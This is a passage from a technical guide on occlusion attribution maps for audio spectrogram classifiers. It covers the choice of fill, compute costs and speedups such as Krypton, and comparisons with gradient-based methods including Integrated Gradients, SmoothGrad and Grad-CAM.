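A correct map can have a large off-axis share. For example, suppose a clip has a dog in the first half and a car in the second. The logits for "dog" and "car" are (0, 0) when everything is hidden and (4, 4) for the original clip. Each half adds 4 to its own class and nothing to the other, so the classifier is additive and a map for either class would be exactly right. With only the first half visible, the logits are (4, 0) and τ is 0.5. This point is about 2.8 from the line and 4 from (0, 0), so the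 off-axis share is 71%.

Some of the 41% to 77% may therefore come from clips that contain several sounds. But García-Peguinho and colleagues found evidence that the fill contributes too. When PANNs trained without masks were given spectrograms with the hidden parts replaced by silence, about 32% of the variation in the off-axis part lay along a single direction, which stayed nearly the same however much of the clip was visible. Other combinations of network and fill showed a different pattern.

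Whether this movement affects a single-class map depends on how the target score is computed. With sigmoid outputs, a fill that raises "White noise" changes the target's score only if it also changes the target's own logit. With softmax outputs, raising the "White noise" logit lowers the target's probability even if the target's logit stays the same. For example, if the target has a logit of 3 and the only other class has 0, the target's probability is 0.95. If the fill raises the other logit to 3, the probability falls to 0.50. A map of softmax probabilities would show this large drop even though the evidence for the target has not changed.

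The logit of the correct class was also far from additive in some cases. With only 2.5% of a clip visible, an additive classifier would on average have covered 2.5% of the distance from the fully hidden logit to the original one, but AST covered about 52% with noise and 36% with the average fill. With more than 75% of the clip visible, the logit for noise-filled clips overshot its original value. The exact figures need caution because these ratios can become very large when the fully hidden clip and the original have almost the same logit. They are still a more direct warning about single-class maps than the off-axis share is, particularly for methods such as KernelSHAP that give weight to almost entirely hidden clips.

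The masks in this experiment typically hid about half of the clip. A sliding window usually hides far less, and García-Peguinho and colleagues did not test that case, so their percentages do not apply directly to ordinary occlusion maps.

### Networks that have seen masks before

SpecAugment overwrites random parts of each spectrogram during training. It chooses a width between 0 and a set maximum, picks a starting point and masks that many consecutive frames at all frequencies. It masks neighbouring mel bands in the same way, over the whole clip. According to *From Masking to Merging* (2026), the maximums for AST are 48 bands and 192 frames, or 1.92 seconds at the usual 10 ms step.

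García-Peguinho and colleagues compared two versions of PANNs, one trained without masks and one trained with them. When they filled the hidden part with silence, the typical variation in off-axis distance between masks of the same clip was 14.6 for the network trained without masks and 7.5 for the one trained with them. The network trained with masks also had a much smaller off-axis distance than the other when little of the clip was visible. With the average fill and with noise, the two networks behaved almost alike, so training with one kind of mask does not seem to teach a network to ignore others.

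Training with masks also had a side effect. For a completely silent clip, the probability of "Silence" was 0.33 from the network trained without masks and 0.035 from the one trained with them. Perhaps the network had learned to ignore empty bins, as occlusion requires, and so became worse at recognising actual silence. This comparison involves only one pair of networks. García-Peguinho and colleagues did not test AST without SpecAugment, because it overfitted and performed notably worse.

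A user who wants a fill that is familiar to the network should check the training code, since "zero" is ambiguous there too. *SpecAugment* masks a normalised array with zeros, which are its average value, while García-Peguinho and colleagues put zeros in the STFT, where they mean silence. The shape of the hidden region also affects how familiar it is. SpecAugment's masks span the full height or full width of the array, so even a small rectangle in the middle may be unfamiliar to a network trained with them.

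### Checks to run on a fill

No fill is best for every classifier and target, but a user can find the worst problems with a few extra runs.

1. Pass a silent recording through the whole pipeline and print the resulting array. These values are silence for this classifier. Compare them with 0 and with the average of some real clips.
2. Fill an entire clip and list the top classes and the target score. Reject the fill if the target scores nearly as high as it does for the original clip.
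3. For each window, measure how much the fill changed the array. If it changed almost nothing, a drop near zero does not show that the region is unimportant.
4. Compute the map with at least two fills that have different blind spots, such as silence and noise averaged over ten draws. Give more weight to peaks that appear with both. If the maps list the top three of ten segments, one shared segment is no better than chance.
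5. Replace the most important window with ordinary background from another part of the clip. If silence causes a large drop and background does not, the classifier may be reacting to the gap.
6. Mix the target sound into background recordings at known times and see which fill recovers those times. Mixing keeps the background audible under the target, so the result should be more familiar to the classifier than a segment that contains the target alone.
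7. Report the fill, the stage at which it enters the pipeline and, for an average, whether it covers the whole array or one frequency and whether it comes before or after the logarithm.

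## What does occlusion cost to compute, and how can the cost be cut?

The cost of an occlusion map depends mainly on how many times the classifier has to run. Suppose a spectrogram has T frames and F bands, and a window of w_t by w_f bins moves s_t frames or s_f bands at a time. The number of positions is

K = (⌊(T − w_t)/s_t⌋ + 1) · (⌊(F − w_f)/s_f⌋ + 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The map takes K + 1 forward passes, including one for the original spectrogram. Software that adds a clipped window at the edge rounds up instead.

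The Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST) has a much larger input than YAMNet. By Gong and colleagues' formula, a ten-second clip has 1,000 frames of 128 bands. They also report that 512 non-overlapping patches of 16 by 16 bins cover the input, which requires 1,024 frames, so the last 24 are presumably padding. The numbers of window positions are as follows.

| Window and stride | YAMNet, 96 by 64 | AST, 1,024 by 128 |
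|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8, stride 8 | 96 | 2,048 |
| 8 by 8, stride 4 | 345 | 7,905 |
| 8 by 8, stride 1 | 5,073 | 123,057 |
| 32 by 32, stride 8 | 45 | 1,625 |

When a map is checked at several window sizes, the smallest window accounts for most of the computation. On YAMNet's array, with strides of a quarter of the window, a 32 by 32 window has 45 positions, a 12 by 12 window has 522, and a 4 by 4 window has 5,673, for a total of 6,240. Using both silence and ten draws of noise as fills requires 11 model runs per position, or 68,640 in all. It makes sense to run the two larger windows first and use the smallest only around their peaks.

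Random fills also led to an extreme number of passes in one published case. For a square image n pixels wide, a window k pixels wide, a stride of one and S draws per position, *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) gives the number of passes as S(n − k + 1)². Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, used ten draws and a 10-pixel window, which comes to about 462,000 passes for an image 224 pixels wide. Their maps took an average of 20, 30 or 70 minutes on a GPU, depending on the network. Later papers cite this as 500,000 passes taking an hour, which is about right for the slowest of the three networks on hardware from 2017 or earlier.

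### Compared with gradients and random masks

A plain gradient map takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes how the output responds to every bin. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) points out that the amount of computation does not grow with the number of regions, as it does for occlusion. According to *There is More to Attention* (2025), a backward pass through an image transformer takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass. A plain gradient therefore takes about as long as three forward passes.

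Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over a series of altered inputs, repeats this work at every step. With 50 steps, it needs the compute of about 150 forward passes, more than the 97 that occlusion needs on YAMNet's array at stride 8. With 200 steps, the fixed number that *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) mentions, it needs the compute of about 600, more than occlusion at stride 4. An adaptive variant in the same paper averages 2,040 steps. Random masks usually need even more compute. RISE used 8,000 masks on one network, and SPES used 20,000.

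*Less is More* (2025) measured the time per clip for audio inputs to ImageBind and LanguageBind, two large models that relate sound to other kinds of data. In the table, HSIC and Sobol are methods that hide many regions at once.

| Method | Passes | ImageBind | LanguageBind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 80 forward, 80 backward | 2.2 s | 8.7 s |
| HSIC | 500 forward | 5.0 s | 14.4 s |
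| Occlusion | 937 and 1,051 forward | 13.2 s | 34.0 s |
| Sobol | 2,112 forward | 20.0 s | 61.7 s |

Each step of Integrated Gradients took roughly two to four times as long as a forward pass in the other methods, which fits the estimate of three.

Computation times from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers report the number of model passes and the hardware used. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), computing an attribution map for a photograph took 21 to 40 ms with the fast gradient-based methods, 0.48 seconds with Integrated Gradients, 0.67 seconds with RISE and 11.0 seconds with occlusion. An earlier test of RISE on a consumer GPU took about 25 seconds per image. The newer RISE time could be shorter because of fewer masks, larger batches or a faster GPU.

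Occlusion compares better with gradient methods when a user needs maps for many classes. Each forward pass returns the scores of all classes, so a user who saves them can make a map for any class without further runs. A gradient map needs a new backward pass for each class. For all 521 YAMNet classes, gradient maps take about as much compute as 1,043 forward passes, compared with 346 for occlusion at stride 4. For one or two classes, the plain gradient still takes far less compute.

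### Waiting time and total cost

The passes of a sliding window do not depend on each other, so they can run at the same time. If a GPU processes m spectrograms per batch and there are g GPUs, the wait is about

⌈K/(m·g)⌉ · t_m

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and t_m is the time for one batch. With batches of 128, the 345 masked spectrograms fit into three batches. This does not make the map 115 times faster, because a large batch takes longer than a single spectrogram. Adding GPUs shortens the wait but leaves the total computation, and hence the electricity or rental bill, about the same. Searching for a mask by gradient descent, as Fong and Vedaldi do, is harder to speed up this way because each of the 300 steps depends on the one before.

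Total compute matters most when occlusion is run on a whole dataset. AudioSet's evaluation set has about 20,000 ten-second clips. At stride 4, AST needs 7,906 passes per clip, or 158 million in total. If a pass takes 10 ms, close to the ImageBind figures, one GPU would need 18 days. Plain gradient maps for the same clips would take about ten minutes. A random sample of 500 clips is often enough to find a shortcut that affects many recordings, and running occlusion on it would take 11 hours.

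With a paid interface, each window position requires a separate request. Suppose a service charges $0.001 per request and the user wants maps for 2,000 clips on YAMNet's grid. The maps would cost $692 at stride 4 and $10,148 at stride 1. If the service also limited users to ten requests a second, the work would take 19 hours at stride 4 and almost 12 days at stride 1, however many computers the user had.

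For very large collections, training a second network to produce maps directly can save computing time overall. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports a training time of about 4.5 hours on four GPUs for an image transformer. The time saved made up for the training time after about 1,200 maps compared with the slowest of three other methods and about 19,000 compared with the fastest, so a user who needs a few hundred maps is better off without the second network.

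### Reusing the original run

Most of the calculations in an occlusion map are repetitions. If a window covers 1% of a spectrogram, the other 99% goes through the first layer of the network unchanged and gives mostly the same values each time. Krypton, a tool that Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou (2019) describe in *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations*, avoids this repetition. The first version supported three convolutional networks. Nakandala, Nagrecha and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental and Approximate Computations for Accelerating Deep CNN Inference*, extended it to other convolutional networks written in PyTorch. It works as follows:

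1. Run the network on the original input and store the output of every layer.
2. For each window position, work out which part of the first layer's output the window can affect.
3. Take the stored values around the window, since the kernels there also read unmasked bins, and paste the fill into them.
4. Apply the layer to this small piece only. The result is the changed patch for the next layer.
5. Repeat for each layer. When a layer needs the whole array, paste the patch into the stored output and run the layer normally.
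6. Process many window positions in one batch, all using the same stored values.

The changed patch grows along the way. If a patch is w_in bins wide and the kernel is k bins wide with a stride of s, the next patch has a width of at most

w_out = ⌈(w_in + k − 1)/s⌉

or the full width of the layer if that is smaller. With 3-bin kernels and a stride of one, an 8-bin window affects 10 positions after one layer, 12 after two and 14 after three. Layers with larger strides shrink the array as well as the patch, so the patch soon covers much of it. YAMNet's last convolutional layer has only 3 by 2 positions, and a window probably affects most of them. The savings come from the early layers.

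Apart from rounding, this method produces the same map as full runs. Nakandala and colleagues calculated that it would let most of the image networks they examined use two to three times fewer operations, with greater savings for larger inputs. YAMNet's input array is much smaller than their 224 by 224 images, so the savings would probably be smaller.

### Two approximations and a factor of 35

Krypton can save more time if the user accepts an approximate map. One option limits the changed patch to a fraction τ of each layer's width and ignores changes outside it. Many more paths lead from the window to the middle of the patch than to its edges, so the edges should usually change little. The program chooses τ using 30 sample images, with a target similarity of 0.9 between the approximate and exact maps, where 1 means identical.

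The other option is adaptive drill-down. It makes a rough map with a large stride S₁, selects the fraction r of regions with the largest drops, and repeats only those with the intended stride S₂. Compared with using S₂ everywhere, the number of passes falls by a factor of

S₁² / (S₂² + r·S₁²)

For S₁ = 16, S₂ = 4 and r = 0.25, the factor is 3.2. However large S₁ becomes, it cannot exceed 1/r.

Nakandala and colleagues tested Krypton with a 16 by 16 window and a stride of 4 on retinal scans, chest X-rays and ordinary photographs. They used an Intel i7-6700 processor and an Nvidia Titan X GPU. The table gives the speedup over full runs in batches, as a range across the three datasets.

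| Network | Exact, CPU | Exact, GPU | Approximate, CPU | Approximate, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 13.8–34.5 | 8.6–16.0 |
| ResNet18 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.9–14.8 | 3.1–6.2 |
| Inception3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 3.7–8.0 | 2.3–4.5 |

The paper's headline speedups, 5 times for exact maps and 35 times for approximate ones, were both measured with VGG16 on a CPU. On a GPU, copying many small pieces of memory takes up much of the time saved, and exact maps for Inception3, which has many branches, took longer to compute than with full runs. The GPU still took less total time than the CPU.

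The 35-fold speedup also depends on the images being retinal scans. Signs of disease usually occupy a small part of a scan, so the researchers set r to 0.1 and the drill-down's target to a fivefold saving. That saving and the exact speedup of 5.4 already multiply to 27. On chest X-rays, where the relevant region can be large, they used r = 0.4 and a twofold saving, and the total speedup was 13.8.

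The similarity target of 0.9 applies only to the limit on patch size. In three examples with VGG16, drill-down alone lowered the similarity to between 0.63 and 0.84. Some loss is unavoidable because most of the map stays at the coarser stride. This loss may not matter to a user who wants only the important region, if the rough map locates it correctly, but it matters more for a study that compares whole maps.

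Reusing computation would save less when occluding time slices of a spectrogram than when occluding squares, because a full-height window leaves nothing to reuse along the frequency axis. The closest test to this case used a network that recognises activities from motion sensors and whose kernels move only along time. Reuse cut the operations from 106 million to 19 million and the CPU time from 0.41 to 0.13 seconds, but made no difference on the GPU, where the full map took 0.01 seconds.

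Krypton needs access to the network's layers, so occlusion is no longer model-agnostic. It also works only when the change to the input is local, so the stored values are useless if the pipeline rescales each clip by its own average after the user applies the fill.

### Why transformers are harder

An 8 by 8 window touches between 4 and 9 of AST's 1,212 overlapping patches, or fewer at the edges of the input. The embeddings of all the other patches enter the first layer unchanged. In that layer, every patch can take in information from every other, so almost all the embeddings change at least slightly. Gong and colleagues present this access to the whole clip, even in the lowest layers, as an advantage of the design, but it means that an exact occlusion map can reuse little computation after the first of the 12 layers.

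*Incrementally-Computable Neural Networks* (Sharir and Anandkumar, 2023) presents a way to reduce the computation needed to rerun a transformer after a small change to its input text. The modified transformer replaces its intermediate values with entries from a limited set. After a small change, the old and new values often map to the same entry, so the program can reuse the earlier result. On a language model with 125 million parameters, processing small edits to a document took a median of 12.1 times fewer operations, with comparable accuracy at classifying documents.

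The same idea might work for AST, but the resulting map would explain the modified network. An occlusion window may also cause larger changes than a small text edit, leaving less to reuse. Reuse is still easier in convolutional networks. *Efficient Spatially Sparse Inference for Conditional GANs and Diffusion Models* (2022) similarly reuses stored values when a user edits part of an image.

### Replacing the extra runs with a gradient

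Uchiyama and colleagues avoid the extra runs altogether in the fast version of their method for video. They use a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes that the score changes along a straight line near the original input. If gᵢ is the gradient of the score at bin i, xᵢ is the original value and vᵢ is the fill, the drop for window k is approximately

d_k ≈ Σ gᵢ · (xᵢ − vᵢ), summed over every i in W_k

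One forward and one backward pass give all the gᵢ, and each window then needs only a sum. On one video network, this reduced the time per map from 0.728 to 0.302 seconds with 196 masks, and from 2.548 to 1.028 seconds with 784. The speedup is only about 2.5 times, and the time still grows with the number of masks, so most of the remaining time probably goes into preparing and combining masks.

The approximation turns occlusion into a gradient method. It never runs the classifier on a masked input, so it cannot measure how the output changes when evidence is removed. For the classifier min(1, a + b), where either cue is enough, the gradient is zero when both are present. The estimated drop for a window that hides both is therefore zero, although the true drop is 1. For ab, where both cues are necessary, the estimated drop for hiding both is 2 instead of 1. The estimate is correct only for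 the additive classifier.

Probabilities near 1 cause an even larger error. If occluding a window lowers a logit from 6 to 0, the sigmoid probability falls by 0.50, but the approximation gives only 0.015 because the curve is almost flat at a logit of 6. Using logits removes this error. The other source of error is the size of the input change, since replacing a loud log-mel bin with silence can change its value by 7 or more.

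Uchiyama and colleagues tested their maps by inserting and deleting pixels in order of importance. Their overall score is the average class probability during insertion minus that during deletion, so higher is better. For two convolutional networks on one dataset, the fast version scored 0.428 and 0.460, compared with 0.489 and 0.507 for real occlusion. In addition to the approximation, the fast version fills each mask with a local average and keeps only the terms that lower the class score. Without these additions, it scored only 0.304 and 0.287, considerably worse than real occlusion. On two other networks, one of them a transformer, the complete fast version scored slightly higher than real occlusion (0.086 against 0.076, and 0.072 against 0.069).

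### Searching from coarse to fine

Adaptive drill-down refines the map once. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, repeat the refinement using only the classifier's inputs and outputs:

1. Hide large, overlapping regions one at a time, filling each with its own average.
2. Add each drop in the score to the map, ignoring any increase.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values on the map.
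4. Split the regions that reach the threshold into smaller overlapping ones and test those.
5. Stop at the smallest allowed size, or when no region reaches the threshold.

On YAMNet's array, their rule would start with 25 windows of about 32 by 20 bins. The classifier can process the regions in each round as one batch, but the rounds must run one after another.

On photographs, the method took 0.94 seconds per map, compared with about 26 for RISE on the same GPU. The difference in quality was much less clear. In a test on 1,000 images, the method's maps scored slightly better than RISE's when the researchers inserted important pixels (0.68 against 0.65, higher is better), but slightly worse when they deleted them (0.43 against 0.40, lower is better).

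The search can discard a region too early. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that it misses separate features that matter more together than individually, such as a backup harmonic outside the first window on a spectrogram, because it hides only one place at a time. The search can also miss evidence for a class if a large window also covers evidence against it, since the two effects cancel and the region never reaches the threshold. Before relying on the result, a user can test a few discarded regions with a small window.

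### Hiding one axis at a time

*What Did the MLLM Hear?*, a September 2026 study of audio language models, reduces the number of passes by occluding only the frequency axis. Hiding each pair of B frequency bands and T moments separately would take B·T passes. The method needs only B passes because it scores the moments from the model's internal values. With the study's ten bands and a clip of 250 moments, it takes 10 masked passes instead of 2,500.

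The same ten passes can be used for every token in the model's answer. Because the earlier tokens stay fixed, one pass gives the probability of each token, just as one pass of a classifier gives the scores of all classes. This matters for models with billions of parameters, where each pass takes a lot of compute.

The accuracy of the frequency half of the map is less clear. In tests on four datasets, the method located sound events in time better than ten other methods. The datasets do not mark the events' frequencies, so the researchers judged the frequency half by eye. A combined score, which measures timing and whether words such as "the" receive little importance, rose by 1.7 to 5.9 points when the researchers added the frequency bands. But they changed another processing step at the same time, and they say the comparison does not isolate the contribution of the bands.

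A user can similarly reduce the number of passes for an ordinary classifier, without access to its internal values, by hiding the T time slices and B frequency bands separately. This takes T + B passes, which for 8-bin regions is 20 instead of 96 on YAMNet's array and 144 instead of 2,048 on AST's. Multiplying the two sets of scores can create false peaks, which a user can catch by hiding the rectangles with the highest products, using one more pass for each.

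## How do occlusion maps differ from gradient-based maps?

A gradient describes how the target score responds to a tiny change in each bin, while occlusion measures its response to a large, user-specified change. Making a bark slightly quieter may not affect a classifier's score, even if removing the bark changes its prediction. The gradient map would then be almost blank where the occlusion map peaks.

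### Five gradient-based maps

The plain gradient is the basis of the other methods. For bin i of a spectrogram x with target score f, it is

g_i = ∂f(x)/∂x_i

Computing the gradient requires the network's weights and software that can differentiate it. Someone with access only to the outputs could estimate the gradient by changing each bin very slightly, one at a time. On YAMNet's array this would take 6,144 extra runs, and a service that rounds its scores would hide most of the resulting changes in them.

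Gradient × Input needs the same access and multiplies each derivative by the bin's value:

x_i · g_i

Multiplying each input value x_i by its gradient gives that feature's exact contribution to the output of a linear model. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel with the value 0 then always scores 0, even if it belongs to the object. In YAMNet's array, 0 represents a magnitude near 1 rather than silence, so the multiplication removes bins near that magnitude from the map and keeps silent ones. Subtracting the value for silence from x_i before multiplying avoids this.

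Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no information, and runs in a straight line to x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In practice, a program averages the gradients at 20 to 300 points. The scores of all bins add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. The user needs access to the model's gradients and has to choose the baseline x′.

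SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of n noisy copies of the input:

(1/n) · Σₖ g(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is random noise with standard deviation σ. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues preferred a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. SmoothGrad needs the same access to the model as the plain gradient.

Grad-CAM works on the output of a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Each kernel in the layer produces a grid of values. If A_k(p) is the value of grid k at position p, and there are Z positions, then

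w_k = (1/Z) · Σ_p ∂f/∂A_k(p)

L(p) = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A_k(p))

Grad-CAM stretches its map L to the size of the input. Computing L requires the values and gradients at the chosen layer, but not the gradients at the input. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values in the map to zero to keep only evidence for the class, so a Grad-CAM map has no equivalent of occlusion's negative scores.

### Occlusion as an average gradient

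Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between tiny and large changes with a model that predicts a person's capital from two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

Gradients are useful for deciding which input to change, while occlusion measures what the present values contribute. Suppose a person has put $100,000 into an investment that pays back $1.05 per dollar and $1,000 into another that pays back $10 per dollar. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Setting each investment to zero in turn, as occlusion does, shows that the first contributes $105,000 to the result and the second only $10,000.

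Ancona and colleagues also show how the two are related. Hiding a single feature by setting it to 0 changes the output by the feature's value times its average gradient:

f(x) − f(x with x_i = 0) = x_i · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i dα, evaluated at x with x_i replaced by α·x_i

Occluding a feature changes the output by the change in that feature's value times the average gradient between the two values. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes between two points gives the total change. Integrated Gradients also multiplies a change in value by an average gradient, but it changes all the features from the baseline at once, whereas occlusion changes one feature and leaves the others at their original values.

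The same relation holds for a window. If the baseline for Integrated Gradients is the spectrogram with one window filled, only the bins in that window change along the path, and by completeness their scores add up to the drop for that window. Shrinking the window to one bin gives single-feature occlusion, and enlarging it to the whole spectrogram gives ordinary Integrated Gradients with the fill as the baseline. A user who has gradients can therefore take the most important window from an occlusion map and see how its drop is divided among its bins.

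### Gradients and the two cues

The two-cue classifiers show what each method can detect. When both cues are present (a = b = 1), the methods give each cue the following scores. Gradient × Input equals the gradient here because both inputs are 1. Integrated Gradients uses a = b = 0 as its baseline.

| Output f | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b), either cue is enough | 0 | 0.5 |
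| ab, both cues are necessary | 1 | 0.5 |
| (a + b)/2, each cue adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For min(1, a + b), the gradient is 0 because a + b is 2, so slightly weakening either cue leaves the output at 1. Integrated Gradients averages the slope for each cue as both rise together from 0 to 1. The output stops growing when each cue reaches 0.5, so the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which averages 0.5. For ab, the slope for one cue equals the value of the other, which rises from 0 to 1 and also averages 0.5.

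In all three cases, the gradient equals the drop from hiding one cue. The two methods differ when a single cue is stronger than necessary. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function equivalent to min(1, x) with x = 2, where the gradient is 0 although removing x lowers the output from 1 to 0. The plain gradient therefore misses any cue that is stronger than the classifier needs, even if it has no backup. Occlusion finds such a cue and misses only those with backups outside the window. Integrated Gradients finds both kinds but, like Shapley values, gives all three classifiers in the table the same scores.

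Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ when the cues have unequal strengths. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, Sundararajan and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. Shapley values give each input 0.5. Hiding either input lowers the output to 0, so occlusion gives each input 1. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring the Integrated Gradients result or the Shapley result is somewhat subjective.

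Occlusion's habit of counting a shared effect several times is the main objection to it in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023). Their example is a network that recognises a study room with the function

f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book

where each object is 1 if present and 0 if absent. With all three present, the output is 5. Occlusion gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, a total of 9, because it credits each object with the whole of the joint effect. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give 3.67, 0.67 and 0.67, which add up to 5. Deng and colleagues consider a method faithful only if the shares of a joint effect add up to that effect. This is a sensible rule for dividing credit, but a user who asks what would happen without the book needs the answer 5.

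### Sensitivity-n

Sensitivity-n is Ancona and colleagues' name for the condition from the discussion of window size, that the scores of any n features add up to their joint drop. In symbols, for every set S of n features,

Σ A_i (over i in S) = f(x) − f(x with all of S set to 0)

Single-feature occlusion satisfies this condition for n = 1. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline satisfies it when n is the total number of features, because it is then the same as completeness.

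Neither can satisfy it for every n unless the model is linear. For n = 1, each score must equal the drop from hiding that feature alone. For n = 2, the drop from hiding any two features together must then equal the sum of their single drops, which is false for any pair that interacts, such as the cues in ab. The same argument applies to Gradient × Input and two related methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, which pass scores backwards through the network by modified rules.

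Occlusion and Integrated Gradients satisfy the condition for every n even when the function is not linear, as long as its features do not interact. Both satisfy it for a² + b², for example, but Gradient × Input gives 2a² and 2b², twice the correct contributions.

Since no method can pass completely, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one came. For each input and each n, they hid 100 random sets of n features and correlated the summed scores with the actual drops in output. They averaged the results over 1,000 inputs per dataset, with n ranging from 1 to about 80% of the features. The tests covered handwritten digits, film reviews and two collections of photographs.

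Single-feature occlusion best identified the few most important features, while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT better captured the joint effect of many. On the reviews, all the methods agreed almost perfectly for a very shallow network, in which each word apparently contributed independently.

Part of occlusion's advantage is built into the test, because its correlation at n = 1 has to be perfect. In a separate, more informative example, the researchers removed pixels from an image of the digit 0 in the order given by each map. The pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, those ranked highest by Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. Integrated Gradients had given high scores to the empty centre of the digit, where changing a single pixel has little effect on the output unless many others are changed with it.

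A larger occlusion window could also have revealed the empty centre. The tests compared gradients only with hiding one pixel at a time, or one word at a time in the reviews, so they do not show that Integrated Gradients captures joint effects better than an 8 by 8 window on a spectrogram. The baseline also mattered for this digit. Background pixels had a value of −1 and the baseline was 0, so both methods changed them. With a baseline of −1, both would have given the empty centre a score of exactly 0.

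### Noise in gradient maps

Gradient maps of photographs often look like scattered dots. Smilkov and colleagues gradually added noise to a picture of a gazelle, too little for a person to notice. The network classified every picture along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply. They suggest that many of the dots come from such local fluctuations, which have little to do with the pixel's importance, and SmoothGrad reduces them by averaging.

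Smilkov and colleagues also consider that the speckle may be accurate and the network may really depend on scattered pixels. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise reflects the model or the limits of the method. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth and judged SmoothGrad by how coherent 200 maps looked, so their results show that it makes maps easier to read, but not that it makes them more faithful.

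Occlusion is less affected by these fluctuations because each drop averages the gradient over a long path. Occlusion maps also look smooth because each bin's value is the average of the drops from several overlapping windows. This averaging would smooth the map even if the individual drops were mostly noise, so smoothness is not evidence that the map is right.

The signs of a gradient map are also harder to interpret. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball, which produces negative gradients if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is bright on a dark background. On a spectrogram, a negative gradient means that making a bin louder would lower the score. A negative gradient at a silent bin can show that the classifier relies on a pause, which occlusion with silence cannot detect. Multiplying the gradient by the bin's difference from a silent baseline would remove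 this information.

### Six cells for a whole clip

Grad-CAM avoids most of the speckle by working on a layer with few positions. On the image networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, its map has 14 by 14 cells before it is stretched to the size of the image. They found that its map for a photograph of a cat and a dog looked very similar to an occlusion map and took far less computation to produce. But Xu and colleagues found Grad-CAM too coarse for retinal scans, where signs of disease can be tiny spots.

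On YAMNet the problem is much worse, because the map has only six cells of about 32 by 32 bins each. The first four harmonics of the violin's A all fall in the lower row of cells, and two clicks 100 ms apart may share a cell. Stretching the map to 96 by 64 bins makes it look smooth, but it still contains only six values. An earlier layer has more positions, but Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM is much worse at telling classes apart there.

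YAMNet averages the six positions in its last convolutional layer and then applies a single linear layer. On a network like this, the Grad-CAM values add up exactly to the logit minus its learned bias, before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. But they divide the score among positions in the convolutional layer, not among regions of the sound. Each position's values depend on a wider area of the spectrogram than its own 32 by 32 bins, so occluding those bins need not lower the logit by the amount on the map.

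### Baselines

Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline much as occlusion depends on its fill. Xu and colleagues show this with a photograph of a baboon. The map emphasised the light parts of the picture when the baseline was black, and the pink face when the baseline was a greyscale copy of the photograph.

The path also passes through inputs that may be unlike any real sound. At the midpoint between silence and the original on YAMNet's array, a bin originally at 0 is about 30 dB quieter, but a bin originally at −3 is only about 18 dB quieter. The contrast between loud and quiet parts is therefore smaller, whereas turning down the volume would lower both by the same number of decibels.

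Xu and colleagues' method, Blur Integrated Gradients, replaces the straight-line path with gradual blurring and so needs no separate baseline. When they blurred the spectrogram of a violin, the network's prediction changed from violin to synthesiser, singing bowl, sine wave and finally silence. They take this as a sign that the path is natural, since the later sounds are smoother. These changes also mean that some of the averaged gradients come from inputs that the network labels as other sounds.

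The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM need no baseline. Gradient × Input implicitly uses a baseline of 0, because multiplying by x_i treats 0 as the absence of a feature. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) cites a finding by Kindermans and colleagues that some maps change when a constant is added to the input in a way that leaves the network's output the same. This can easily happen with spectrograms. For example, one copy of a classifier might receive arrays standardised to a mean of 0, while another subtracts the mean inside its first layer. Their outputs and plain gradients are identical, but their Gradient × Input maps differ, as do their occlusion maps if the user fills the occluded regions of both arrays with 0.

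*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every attribution method depends on choices of this kind. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some disagreement between an occlusion map and a gradient map is therefore normal and does not by itself show that either contains an error.

### Sanity checks with random networks

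A map that looks the same for every network cannot explain what a particular network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several gradient-based methods for this fault in two ways:

- They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down to the input, and compared the maps before and after.
- They trained a network on data with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

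The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. Its sharp, attractive maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

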